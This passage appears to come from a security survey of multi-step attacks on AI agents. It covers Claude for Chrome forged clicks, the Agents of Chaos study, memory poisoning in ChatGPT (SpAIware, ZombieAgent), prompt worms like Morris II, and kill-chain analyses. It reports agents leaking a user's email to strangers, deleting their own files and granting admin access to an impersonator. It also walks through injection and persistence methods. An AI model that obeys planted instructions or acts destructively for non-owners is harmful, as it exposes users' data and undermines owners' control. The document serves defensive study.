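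Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 under the default setting, "Ask before acting", where the user would see an approval request for a task she had not started and could refuse it. The rating rose to 9.6 for the same faulty code under "Act without asking", where the task would run at once.

Manifold showed that a forged click started the task. To steal the user's email, an attacker would also need a way to obtain what Claude had read. The attacker could, for example, send her a message containing an injection and then use the forged click to make Claude open her inbox. The Hacker News does not report a test of this combination.

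Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's report the day after receiving it in May, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem as part of ClaudeBleed. It said the earlier ClaudeBleed report remained open pending a complete fix. The Hacker News examined the version of the extension released on 7 July and found that it still accepted forged clicks. By 14 July, Anthropic had neither fixed this nor replied publicly. As of 16 July, Hexnode, which sells device-management software, knew of no real attacks.

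Manifold had also reported that a parameter in the address of Claude's side panel could start it with all approval requests turned off. Anthropic replied that only its own extension set this parameter, for tasks that the user had already agreed to run unattended. That is a good reason to consider the parameter harmless by itself, but if another flaw let an outsider set it, the attacker could combine it with a forged click, and the default setting would no longer protect users.

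### Twenty researchers and six agents

The attacks on Copilot and Claude for Chrome required someone to study a particular product. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found that people could do a good deal of damage just by talking to agents.

A paper published in February 2026 describes a test of six agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal assistants. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a lasting memory, and access to email and the chat service Discord. It could run any command, with no restrictions on its tools. Each also had an owner, who was supposed to be in charge. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper reports eleven case studies and five further cases in which the agents resisted.

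Most of the failures required only conversation. One researcher told Ash, an agent he did not own, that he urgently needed some information. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and later the contents of nine of the unrelated ones. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number that appeared in an email, but when the researcher asked for the emails themselves, it returned them in full, including the number.

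Another researcher, Alex, had a genuine complaint, because Ash had named Alex and five colleagues in a public post without their consent. Alex rejected each remedy Ash offered until Ash had removed the names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. Ash agreed to stay after the owner told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone.

Some attacks that consumed resources were just as simple. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each disabled one agent's email. Two other agents, told to keep replying to each other, did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which was more of a nuisance than a serious expense.

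A researcher impersonated Ash's owner by changing his Discord display name to the owner's. Ash noticed that his permanent user number did not match. But when he opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash accepted him as the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave him administrative access. The user number reliably identified the owner, but nothing forced the agent to check it before obeying. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's number to the agent's instructions, though the model would still have to make the comparison itself.

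The most elaborate successful attack involved memory poisoning, in which the attacker planted a link to an editable document in Ash's memory. It took planning and some familiarity with online documents, but no programming. Two of the eleven case studies were not attacks. In one, the model provider cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects, and in the other, two agents worked out how to download a research paper.

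Attempts that looked more technical did worse. The agent refused a researcher's encoded instructions, text inside an image, false configuration commands and more than 14 variations on tags claiming special authority. Shapira and colleagues suggest that low-effort social attacks may be a more immediate threat to deployed agents than technical jailbreaks.

They may be right, but the comparison between technical and conversational attacks is uneven. Several of the technical attempts asked for plainly harmful things, such as spreading false warnings or explaining how to start a car without its key. The conversational attacks often asked for things an assistant does every day, such as listing emails. The agents may have been reacting to the request more than to the technique. The choice of model may also matter, since most of the successful attacks were on agents that used Kimi. But the Claude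 agents still carried out most of the file and system commands that another non-owner gave them.

Case studies can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Nine successful attacks and five resisted ones do not imply a 64% success rate, because the researchers selected the cases and did not record every failed attempt. Several people had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The agents also had very broad permissions, and their setup needed frequent repairs. A company that gave an agent access to one mailbox and no command line would face fewer of these failures, though it could still lose the contents of the mailbox.

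### What approval and narrow permissions can do

Asking a person to approve each important action could have interrupted most of these attacks. This safeguard only works if the request reaches someone who has the authority to decide, can see what the action involves and is willing to refuse it.

The researcher who had complained about an undeleted email wanted Ash to erase a message containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for this. It proposed resetting its whole email setup and twice asked her, rather than its owner, to confirm. After she agreed, Ash lost access to its email, and the owner had to reinstall the software. The secret message was still on the email provider's server.

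An attacker may also be able to answer the request. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes a test by the company Forever Security. Dispatch lets users send tasks to Claude on a desktop computer, where Claude can run commands. In the test, an extension running on claude.ai used Dispatch to ask Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, but another message in the user's name persuaded it to continue.

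The approval requests appeared on the web page that the extension controlled, and a script clicked every "Allow" button. The package then ran code on the computer, though in the test it only opened the calculator. The extension could not have reached requests shown in the desktop application.

Anthropic accepted the report as valid in May but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found itself. The researchers say Anthropic told them in October that it would retire Dispatch. Weizman argues in *ThisBash Escape* that other Claude features share the same design, but has not yet published a test of them.

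Even when the right person receives an accurate request, she may approve it without much thought. In Anthropic's experiment with a coding agent, only about one in seven testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Human approval is better than no check, but it is a poor reason to give an agent more permissions. Huang and colleagues attribute careless approvals to "approval fatigue", the habit of approving frequent requests without reading them. This explanation is plausible and suggests that an agent should rarely ask for approval. However, their study assumes the habit and does not measure it.

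In August 2026, Anthropic ended the trial period of its Chrome extension and made a classifier the default way of approving actions, though users can still approve each one themselves. The classifier blocks actions that do not match the user's original request, and separate probes check the content Claude reads for injections.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, in tests, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without these safeguards and none succeeded with them. Most of the improvement over the previous year came from the model, since the rate without safeguards for the older Opus 4.5 was 17.6%, and probes alone had reduced that only to 16.7%.

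These tests used malicious instructions in web content. A forged click is a different problem because the classifier compares an action with the user's request, and the forged click supplies a false request. If the forged request is to read the user's email, reading it matches the request. The announcement does not discuss requests from other extensions, so the good results should not reassure users worried about them.

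Narrow permissions limit what an attack can do even if nobody notices it. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent ran on the same machine as its email software and could have altered stored messages directly. A researcher tried to persuade it to do so, and it refused every time. If the software had been on another machine, the owner would not have had to rely on those refusals. Similarly, Copilot could not have turned off its approval requests if it had been unable to edit the settings file.

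Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, similarly distinguishes bugs in a browser agent, which its maker can fix, from the authority the agent has while it works, which no patch changes. Fixing the forged-click bug would close one route to the user's Gmail account, but Claude would still have access to the account and might still find a malicious message there.

Limiting an assistant's permissions interferes with some tasks more than others. An assistant that reports late deliveries to an employee's manager could have permission to read the purchasing database and to email only that manager. An instruction hidden in a supplier's email could still distort the report, but the assistant could not forward invoices to a stranger, however persuasive the email was. If the employee also wanted it to write to suppliers, the company could require her approval for each new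 recipient and show her the full address and message in a window that the assistant cannot control. These requests would be few enough that she might read them.

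## How memory, retrieval and links between agents make an attack last and spread

An injected instruction normally stops working when the user closes the chat, because the next chat starts with a fresh context window. It lasts longer if the system stores it and later retrieves it, and it can spread if the system passes it to other people's assistants.

### Stored documents and long-term memory

Planted text can remain inactive in an email, document or calendar entry until somebody asks a question that matches it and a search component retrieves it, as in EchoLeak. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence. The attacker needs only a way to add text to the data being searched.

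Planted text can also enter long-term memory, where an assistant keeps facts about its user, such as her job or her preferred report layout. If the assistant loads every memory into every conversation, the model receives the planted text whatever she asks about. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-independent persistence and say that it guarantees reactivation, though the model may not obey the text it receives. The attacker's first step is harder, however, because they must get the assistant to save the text as though it were a fact about the user.

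Memory systems differ in which memories they give the model. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT as placing all its memories in the context window, while Mem0, a separate memory program, searches for those most similar to the question. A false memory in Mem0 therefore has to resemble the question to be retrieved, much like a poisoned document.

An operator can remove a poisoned document by deleting it from the store and the search index, but finding it among thousands of ordinary emails is hard. Deletion also comes too late if the assistant has already copied the document's instruction into memory. The user then has to find the false entry in her list of memories. According to Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, planted memories in ChatGPT remain until the user deletes them. The list is much shorter than a mailbox, but she has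 to think to check it, and a well-written false memory resembles a real preference.

Brodt and colleagues also suggest filtering retrieved text and asking the user to confirm each new memory. Wiping the memory regularly would remove planted text that nobody had noticed, but it would also delete everything else stored there.

### From SpAIware to ZombieAgent

In 2024 Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, built an attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware from two weaknesses that OpenAI already knew about. He had reported in April 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through image URLs. That December, OpenAI added a check on these URLs, but only in the web version. Because the check ran in the program on the user's device, the macOS and Android apps that followed still had the flaw. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed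 the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

The image leak alone affected one chat, and a false memory alone could mislead the user but not send anything out. SpAIware combined them by planting a false memory that instructed the app to leak data through images. After a single visit to a malicious page, the Mac app sent the attacker everything the user typed and every answer it gave, in that chat and all later ones.

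In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the Mac app by closing the image route used to steal data. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* notes that web pages and documents could still plant lasting memories, which an attacker could exploit after finding another way to extract data.

SpAIware's instruction could not change once it was in memory. Rehberger's next demonstration, ZombAI, removed that limit in October 2024. He planted a memory that made ChatGPT keep checking GitHub for new commands, so the attacker could change the task at any time. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes compromised copies of ChatGPT that all take updated instructions from one central system. Security engineers call such a channel command and control. It requires access to outside content, so the assistant can fetch new commands, and persistent memory, so the instruction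 to check for them remains after the chat ends.

By 2025 OpenAI had added three more barriers. ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat that had already used connectors, the links to services such as Gmail. It also could not open an attacker's web address from memory or alter addresses to add data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, got around all three.

The barrier between memory and connectors worked in only one order, so ChatGPT could still read its memory and then open Gmail. A file the user shared planted a rule in memory telling ChatGPT to read a certain email from the attacker and carry out its instructions before answering any message. The web address therefore came from the email, not from memory. The ban on altering addresses failed because an assistant can also reveal information by choosing which unaltered addresses to open. Radware showed that an attacker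 with the same access to memory could falsify a user's stored medical history and cause ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT from opening links that came from emails. As with SpAIware, the fix blocked a route for sending data out. Radware claims a 100% success rate for an upgraded version of the attack but does not give the number of attempts.

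### How often a planted memory works

For the attack to work, the assistant has to save the false memory, retrieve it later and act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested these steps separately on six models, using 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about the user's preferences or the assistant's behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. When the memories were meant to change what an agent did with its tools, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%.

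A separate model then selected which memories to load into later conversations. It selected the false one at least 90% of the time when the conversation was about a related subject and at most 18% of the time when it was not. Across all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41–74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in 3–66% of related agent tasks. On unrelated subjects, it succeeded at most 5% of the time.

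The team also took some attacks that had worked in the main tests and tried them by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The success rate across all attempts may be lower than this 96%, since these attacks had already worked, but outsiders could still plant memories in ChatGPT well after the SpAIware repair.

Automation Switch reports that, over 60 days in early 2026, Microsoft observed 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant memories through prompts.

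Agents that keep their memory in ordinary files face the same problem. Forkast describes MemGhost, in which one email made an agent write a lasting instruction into such a file. The whole attack worked in 87.5% of 56 tests on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's tools. An earlier attack called Zombie Agents, unrelated to Radware's, was much less practical. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) point out in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that it needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent.

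A memory used for months also contains a lot of ordinary material. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how much this helps. An agent using GPT-5.6-Luna worked through sequences of 5 to 60 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Each task began in a new session, but all shared one memory. During the first task, a single tool result contained a hostile instruction, such as to send $10 to a particular account, and the attacker did nothing after that. The team ran 31 sequences with four attacker goals on each of five memory programs, once starting with an empty memory and once with a memory built from about 50 ordinary conversations.

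| Memory program | Later tasks hijacked, empty start | Later tasks hijacked, filled start | Runs hijacked at least once, empty start | Runs hijacked at least once, filled start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |
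| Mean of the five | 8.0% | 2.8% | 40.5% | 22.3% |

Ordinary content cut the average share of hijacked tasks by about two thirds. Much of that drop came from Letta, where the attack stopped working altogether. For the other four programs, the average fell by a little under half, from 6.5% to 3.5%. The share of runs with at least one hijacked task fell less, because the attack had many chances in each run.

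The ordinary memories helped mainly by keeping the planted instruction out of many search results. A-MEM retrieved the instruction in 70% of later tasks when the memory started empty and in 38% when it started full. Once the instruction was retrieved, the agent carried it out about 12% of the time in both cases.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much steeper fall in a simpler test. An ordinary user tried to make a hospital's agent confuse two patients by planting false entries in a memory that all staff shared. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty and 6.67% when it already held six ordinary entries. The test used one question about one patient, and 6.67% cannot result from the 50 attempts that the paper describes, so the true number of attempts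 is unclear. The attack succeeded more often, 38% of the time, when the agent loaded ten memories for each question instead of three.

Sunil and colleagues infer that the millions of records in a real hospital would make the attack very difficult, but this is true only if those records compete with the false one. Two of the six ordinary entries concerned the patient under attack, and those two probably did most to hinder it. A company's memory might hold a million entries of which only the attacker's mentions a certain supplier's bank account.

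Attackers can also tailor the planted text to the memory program. Yang and colleagues had a model revise the text for each program, using separate practice tasks. When all the tasks were of the same general kind and the memory started empty, the revisions raised the share of later tasks hijacked through Letta from 15% to 46%. With Graphiti, the revised text succeeded less often during the task when the agent first read it (4%, down from 23%) but slightly more often afterwards. Testing only the agent's immediate reaction would have made the revised attack look weaker.

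Deleting the original planted entry may not be enough to remove an attack, because an agent that obeys the planted instruction may save a record of having done so. With the revised attacks, 37–63% of the later tasks in which planted text appeared included a copy that the system had written or altered after the original attack. Deleting only the first entry would have left those copies in place.

Filters have not solved the problem. Leong (2026), in *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, tested six defences on nine open models, and four barely changed the attack success rate. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, conclude that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning. One reason may be that a false preference looks harmless when it arrives. Sunil and colleagues used a model to filter candidate memories by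 scoring their trustworthiness. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, which kept the memory safe but made it useless. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with perfect scores, and 54 of the 82 were malicious.

### How planted text spreads

Planted text can spread if the model that follows it also puts a copy where another model will read it. The copy might travel between users in an email, or between applications through a shared database or code repository that one program writes to and another reads. It might also pass between agents when one agent's output is the next one's input. A copy sent by a confused deputy comes from a colleague's real account, which further helps the attack.

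Researchers have shown self-spreading attacks of this kind only in tests. The best known is Morris II, an email worm that Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described in March 2024. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one system to the next. Morris II targeted assistants that stored incoming mail and retrieved it when drafting replies. The hostile message combined a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the message into the reply, and a harmful task such as adding private information from the mailbox. When the reply reached another user, that user's assistant stored it, and the process could begin again.

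The researchers tested this on 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five of the generated messages compromised a new assistant, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper stresses that this shows such a worm is feasible, and that nobody has observed one spreading on public email systems.

Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (October 2024) describes an attack that spreads between agents that pass work to one another. A hostile instruction enters through a web page, PDF or email that one agent reads, and each agent that receives it passes it on with its own output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) relays a warning that a compromised agent might reword the instruction before passing it on, which would make it harder for a filter to recognise. If the agents belong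 to different companies, no single company can see the instruction's whole route.

ZombieAgent's hostile email instead made ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same email to each address. Brodt and colleagues classify this as self-replication, but the server made the copies. An email provider could have stopped the spread by blocking the server's messages, whereas copies of a message like Morris II come from many legitimate accounts, so they are harder to block.

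### When an attack grows and when it dies out

Whether a self-copying message takes off depends on how many new senders each infected assistant creates. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, *R*. For an email worm,

*R* = recipients per message × share whose assistant reads it × success rate × chance of resending.

Suppose an infected assistant sends one message to 20 people. Half of them have an assistant that reads it, 20% of those assistants follow the instruction, and 60% of the assistants that follow it send it on. All these numbers are invented for illustration. They give

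*R* = 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

Each round then has on average 1.2 times as many senders as the one before, so one sender leads to about six in the tenth round and 38 in the twentieth. If the company limited automatic messages to ten recipients, *R* would fall to 0.6 and each round would on average be smaller than the last. The attack would reach an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 senders, including the original one, before dying out. Halving any of the other factors would have the same effect, so a defender can choose whichever is easiest to reduce.

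Because *R* is an average, whether an outbreak survives its early stage depends a good deal on luck. With *R* at 1.2 and recipients' assistants behaving independently, an outbreak that begins with one sender has about a 67% chance of dying out. If an attacker started ten separate outbreaks, the chance of all ten dying out would be about 2%. Growth later slows as more messages reach assistants that are already infected. This slowdown comes quickly among colleagues who mostly write to each other.

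The calculation assumes that each infected assistant sends only one message, but text that stays in a mailbox or memory may produce several before anyone removes it. If *R* is 0.3 for one message, it becomes 1.5 for an assistant that sends five to different people, so an attack that would have died out can grow. At the rate reported for Morris II, an attack would grow only if each infected assistant sent more than five messages, all to people with equally vulnerable assistants, before somebody removed the text.

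The success rate may also change as the text passes from one system to the next. *Mind Viruses* (2026) therefore measures infection separately at each hop along a chain of agents. Each agent has an isolated workspace with a memory file. It counts as infected only if its files substantially contain the planted idea and instructions likely to make it spread the idea again when it next runs. In one example, the infection rate at the third hop is about 16%. At that rate, each agent would have to reach at least seven others for the infection to keep growing.

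*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) distinguishes an agent whose memory keeps only the attacker's goal from one whose memory also keeps enough of the instructions to pass them on. The first agent can still do harm, but it does not spread the attack to other agents. A memory program that shortens what it stores might therefore stop an attack from spreading without making the infected agent safe.

*AgentWorm* (2026) used test results to project how infections would spread in a larger network. The tests followed chains of up to five hops, with ten chains for each condition. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. The projection multiplies each agent's number of contacts per cycle by the attack success rate to get new infections per cycle. In the baseline case, operators clear 5% of infections each cycle.

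An infection can spread even when each infected agent infects fewer than one other per cycle. If operators clear 5% of infections per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, so an agent that infects 0.1 others per cycle infects an average of two before it recovers. The paper treats more than one new infection per cycle as a guarantee of an outbreak. That threshold is too high, and exceeding it doesn't guarantee an outbreak because the infection can still die out early by chance.

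Even under an extreme assumption, the model predicts that 37–58% of agents would remain infected in the long run. Nobody observed those levels. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studied worms that cross between agent platforms, but also only in controlled research environments. The model also gives every agent the same number of contacts. In a real company, a few agents with access to everyone's mailbox might affect the spread more than the average number of contacts does, and cleaning those agents first could stop an outbreak that the model predicts would continue.

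## What surveys and incident records show about multi-step attacks

Tests like those of Morris II show that a multi-step attack can work, but not how often attackers use one. Reviews of papers show which attacks researchers have studied, which may not be the ones criminals use. Collections of demonstrations show that particular chains worked against particular products. Only records of real attacks can show what criminals do and how much damage they cause, and those records leave out anything nobody noticed or reported.

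### A systematic review with one entry for multi-stage attacks

For their 2025 systematic review of work on LLM security, Moia and colleagues followed a documented search procedure so that others could check what they included. They searched four databases and found 2,217 records. They removed 214 duplicates, rejected 1,567 records on the title or abstract, and read the other 436 in full. Of these, they dropped 199 that they judged too thin or only loosely relevant and set aside 81 that were reviews. The references in the remaining 156 led them to another 42 works, for a total of 198.

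The catalogue lists 52 threats. It cites one work for "multi-stage exploit", two for "agent infection", in which hostile instructions spread between agents, and ten for the simplest kind of jailbreak, which manipulates the model's instructions. Researchers probably publish fewer tests of multi-stage attacks because these usually require a whole system with retrieval and tools, while anyone with access to a chatbot can test a jailbreak. The low citation count therefore doesn't show that multi-stage attacks are rare.

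Moia and colleagues also rated each threat's severity by two standard methods. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which also produced EchoLeak's two scores, runs from 0 to 10. OWASP's method rates likelihood and impact from 0 to 9 each, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to compare the threats.

| Threat | CVSS score | OWASP likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|
| Running an attacker's code | 8.3 (high) | 60.8 (critical) |
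| Agent infection | 7.5 (high) | 51.7 (critical) |
| Multi-stage exploit | 7.5 (high) | 48.9 (critical) |
| Plain jailbreak | 7.6 (high) | 20.7 (high) |
| Theft of user data | 3.1 (low) | 24.4 (high) |

Six of the 52 threats are critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS. A multi-stage exploit also scores much higher than a plain jailbreak under OWASP's method, but slightly lower under CVSS. The CVSS score is lower partly because the attack is complex and requires the victim to do something, such as ask about a web page. OWASP's method leaves out the victim's part but includes how hard the attacker would be to trace, and that factor accounts for half the difference in impact between the two threats.

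These ratings therefore can't show whether combined attacks are more dangerous. Moia and colleagues describe them as reference points rather than exact measurements, and they assumed in each case that the system had the weakness and lacked an effective safeguard. The ratings also depend heavily on the scenario. Theft of user data scores 3.1 in their list, but one assessor gave EchoLeak, a real flaw that allowed such theft, a 7.5, and the other gave it a 9.3.

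They then rated the risks again for four deployments. For a company training its own chatbot model, the highest score was 8.9, for an attacker who poses as a legitimate software supplier. For a chatbot that runs entirely on the user's device, the highest score was 6.4, for a risk involving malware. A cloud application that runs code written by its model scored 7.1 for the risk that the code is harmful. An agent that reads email also scored 7.1 for that risk, and 7.5 for leaks of the data it collects from a phone's sensors.

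The same threat's score can also vary by deployment. Impersonating a user scored 6.4 for the cloud application but 5.0 for the on-device chatbot, where the attacker needs either the device itself or malware on it.

A chatbot without tools can still face a combined attack. Moia and colleagues describe a user who copies text from a malicious web page into a chatbot without noticing the instructions hidden in it. Those instructions might contain a jailbreak, which the user would then submit unknowingly.

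### Eight stages in a system's life

The June 2026 survey by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang organises attacks by the point at which they enter a system. Its eight stages are:

1. collecting the training data
2. pretraining, when the model learns from that data
3. further training that shapes the model's behaviour, including its refusals
4. packaging and supplying the model
5. retrieval and memory
6. prompting
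7. the use of tools and agents
8. deployment and maintenance

Attacks with the same name can pose quite different problems depending on the stage they target. An operator can delete a poisoned document from a retrieval store, but that does not undo its effect on a model that has already learned from it.

The stages also make it easier to describe an attack that passes through several of them. In one of the survey's examples, a malicious document influences what the system retrieves, then slants a summary, triggers a tool call, and hides the evidence in the report the user reads. A test that sends one prompt and scores one answer would miss most of this. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that components that are safe separately can still interact unsafely.

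The argument is convincing, and EchoLeak is a good example of it. But the survey does not measure how often weaknesses combine, or how much more an attacker gains from combining them than from using each alone. Its authors chose papers selectively, starting with well-known ones, following citations, and checking the result against practitioners' lists, because they wanted to organise the field rather than cover all of it. The number of combinations they describe is therefore not an estimate of how common combinations are.

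Their risk score has a similar limitation. They write it as

*R* = *f*(*E*, *F*, *I*, *D*, *O*),

where *E* is the system's exposure, *F* is how feasible the attack is, *I* is its impact, *D* is the maturity of the defences, and *O* is how well the operator could reconstruct events afterwards. They do not specify the function *f*. A security team can use the five letters as a checklist, but cannot calculate whether a second weakness adds a little to the risk or multiplies it.

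The survey's priorities for deployment are more definite, though they also rest on judgement. It gives medium priority to a public chatbot without tools, and high priority to assistants that search private documents, run commands or handle email. These assistants get high priority even if attacks on them succeed less often, because a successful attack can do more damage.

### How one threat affects another

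Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), sets out six principles about how threats are related. Maloyan considers it too difficult to formulate theorems that would hold for all LLMs, and instead offers what Maloyan calls well-founded assumptions.

| Proposed link | Support given for it |
|---|---|
| Extracting training data is one way of leaking sensitive information | True by definition, and the bound drawn from it is labelled an assumption |
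| Prompt injection can deliver a jailbreak, but a separate detector may still catch it | Earlier research on attacks |
| Random variation in answers hinders precise attacks but also hides flaws from testers | Mostly reasoning, with some citations |
| Memorised links between people and sensitive attributes increase both bias and privacy risks | Earlier research |
| A compromised supplier's component compromises the plug-ins that depend on it | Reasoning about dependence, and industry guidance |
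| Defences can reduce accuracy or usefulness | Earlier research |

None of the six principles comes with new data on the strength of the link it describes. The research Maloyan cites mostly supports the links between privacy, bias and accuracy, which matter for designing models but have little to do with chains of attacks. The two links that matter most for such chains, from injection to jailbreaking and from a supplier's component to a plug-in, are plausible but come without probability estimates.

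The thesis gives a formula for supply chains. If a system has *n* components, each independently vulnerable with probability *p*, the probability that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With 100 components at 1% each, this is 63%. The same formula applies to an attacker with several alternative routes, so it describes how small risks accumulate, but not how one flaw makes another easier to exploit.

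Maloyan also defines a diagram that would come closer to showing this. Each point is a vulnerability, and an arrow runs from one to another if the first can lead to the second, for instance from a supplier's flaw to a backdoor in a model. Maloyan leaves drawing the diagram for a real system to whoever audits it. With measured probabilities on the arrows, an operator could use it to find which single repair would break the most chains.

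### Seven stages and 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues took a more empirical approach and collected published attacks. They use the word "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and describe how such an attack proceeds with a "kill chain", a sequence of stages that security engineers have long used for computer intrusions. Their version has seven stages:

1. **Initial access:** the attacker's text enters the context window.
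2. **Privilege escalation:** the attacker overcomes the model's restrictions, usually with a jailbreak.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the model, following the text, looks for useful files, tools and connections.
4. **Persistence:** the text remains somewhere from which it can act again.
5. **Command and control:** the attacker sends new instructions.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack reaches other programs, agents or users.
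7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker steals data, moves money or does whatever else was intended.

In an attack on a large language model system, reconnaissance comes after entry, rather than before it as in an ordinary intrusion, because someone who plants text on a web page may not know which application will read it. Attacks can also skip or merge stages.

ForcedLeak, a 2025 demonstration against Salesforce's Agentforce, included four of the stages. Researchers submitted hostile instructions through a public sales enquiry form, and the instructions stayed in the customer records until the agent retrieved them. The agent then followed them and sent customer data to a domain on its list of approved sites. The researchers had bought that domain for $5 after its registration expired.

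Brodt and colleagues classified 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026 in this way. A count of their table, row by row, gives these totals:

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 (58%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 (71%) |
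| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 (61%) |

The paper's abstract reports at least 21 cases that cross four or more stages, but its introduction reports at least 15. A row-by-row count gives 22, which matches the paper's summary table. The 15 appears to cover only the last period. Neither statement is strictly wrong, since both give minimums, but a reader who quotes the introduction will understate the total by seven.

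No case in this collection has more than five stages. Reconnaissance appears in only one case, and command and control in only two, ZombAI and Reprompt. The long attacks are the ones that persist, spread or do both.

### Whether attacks are getting longer

Brodt and colleagues conclude that within three years attacks went from two or three stages to "routinely" four or more. Most of that increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figure rests on three cases. After that, the average number of stages barely changed, from 3.75 in 2024 to 3.95 in the last period. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% to 71%, but chance could easily explain this. If the 22 attacks with four or more stages were distributed at random among the 33 cases from 2024 onward, a rise at least this large would occur about 35% of the time.

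The trend also depends on how stages are separated, and Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are not always sharp. They find initial access, privilege escalation and a harmful action in 33 of the 36 cases, so one more stage brings any of these cases to four. Often that stage is retrieval-dependent persistence, which can be as little as a hostile email staying in a mailbox until a search finds it. If this kind of persistence is excluded, the number of cases with four or more stages falls to 0 of 3, 5 of 12 and 12 of 21. The counts still increase, but they total only 17 cases.

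The treatment of web pages is a bigger problem for the trend. Brodt and colleagues count a waiting email as persistent but not a waiting web page, although a poisoned page also stays in place and can affect every assistant that later visits it. Both three-stage attacks from 2023 used such pages. If web pages counted, the totals would be 2 of 3 (67%), 8 of 12 (67%) and 16 of 21 (76%), and the sharp rise after 2023 would disappear. Brodt and colleagues could reasonably reply that an assistant searches its user's mailbox repeatedly and may visit a given page only once.

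Some similar attacks also have different numbers of stages in the table. Two demonstrations against Claude's computer-use feature, from October 2024 and December 2025, began with a visit to a web page and ended with the attacker's code running on the computer. The table lists three stages for the earlier one and four for the later one, which includes lateral movement through the application's permissions. The attacks may have differed in a way the table does not record. The table lists privilege escalation for EchoLeak because Copilot automatically mixed the email with other material, although the email did not have to overcome a refusal.

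One doubtful choice, though, makes an attack look shorter. The memory ZombieAgent planted in ChatGPT contained an instruction to follow directions in an email from the attacker. The attacker could presumably have changed those directions by sending another email. The table does not count this as command and control. If it did, ZombieAgent would be the only case with six stages.

The choice of cases also matters. Brodt and colleagues describe them as prominent and do not report a fixed search like the one Moia and colleagues used. A simple prompt injection was news in 2023, but by 2025 a researcher probably needed a more elaborate attack to get the same attention, so prominent cases could become longer even if typical ones did not. The collection also depends heavily on a few people. Johann Rehberger, who built SpAIware and ZombAI, is credited with 12 of the 36 cases. Ben Nassi, one of the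 paper's authors, helped create three others, all of which are among the nine with five stages. Eight of the 21 cases in the last period date from August 2025, when two large security conferences took place.

Nearly all the cases are researchers' demonstrations. Researchers have good reason to carry an attack through to its most alarming result, because that may persuade the supplier to fix the flaw, whereas a thief can stop after getting the money or data. So even if every demonstration were classified perfectly, we could infer little from them about how many steps criminal attacks take.

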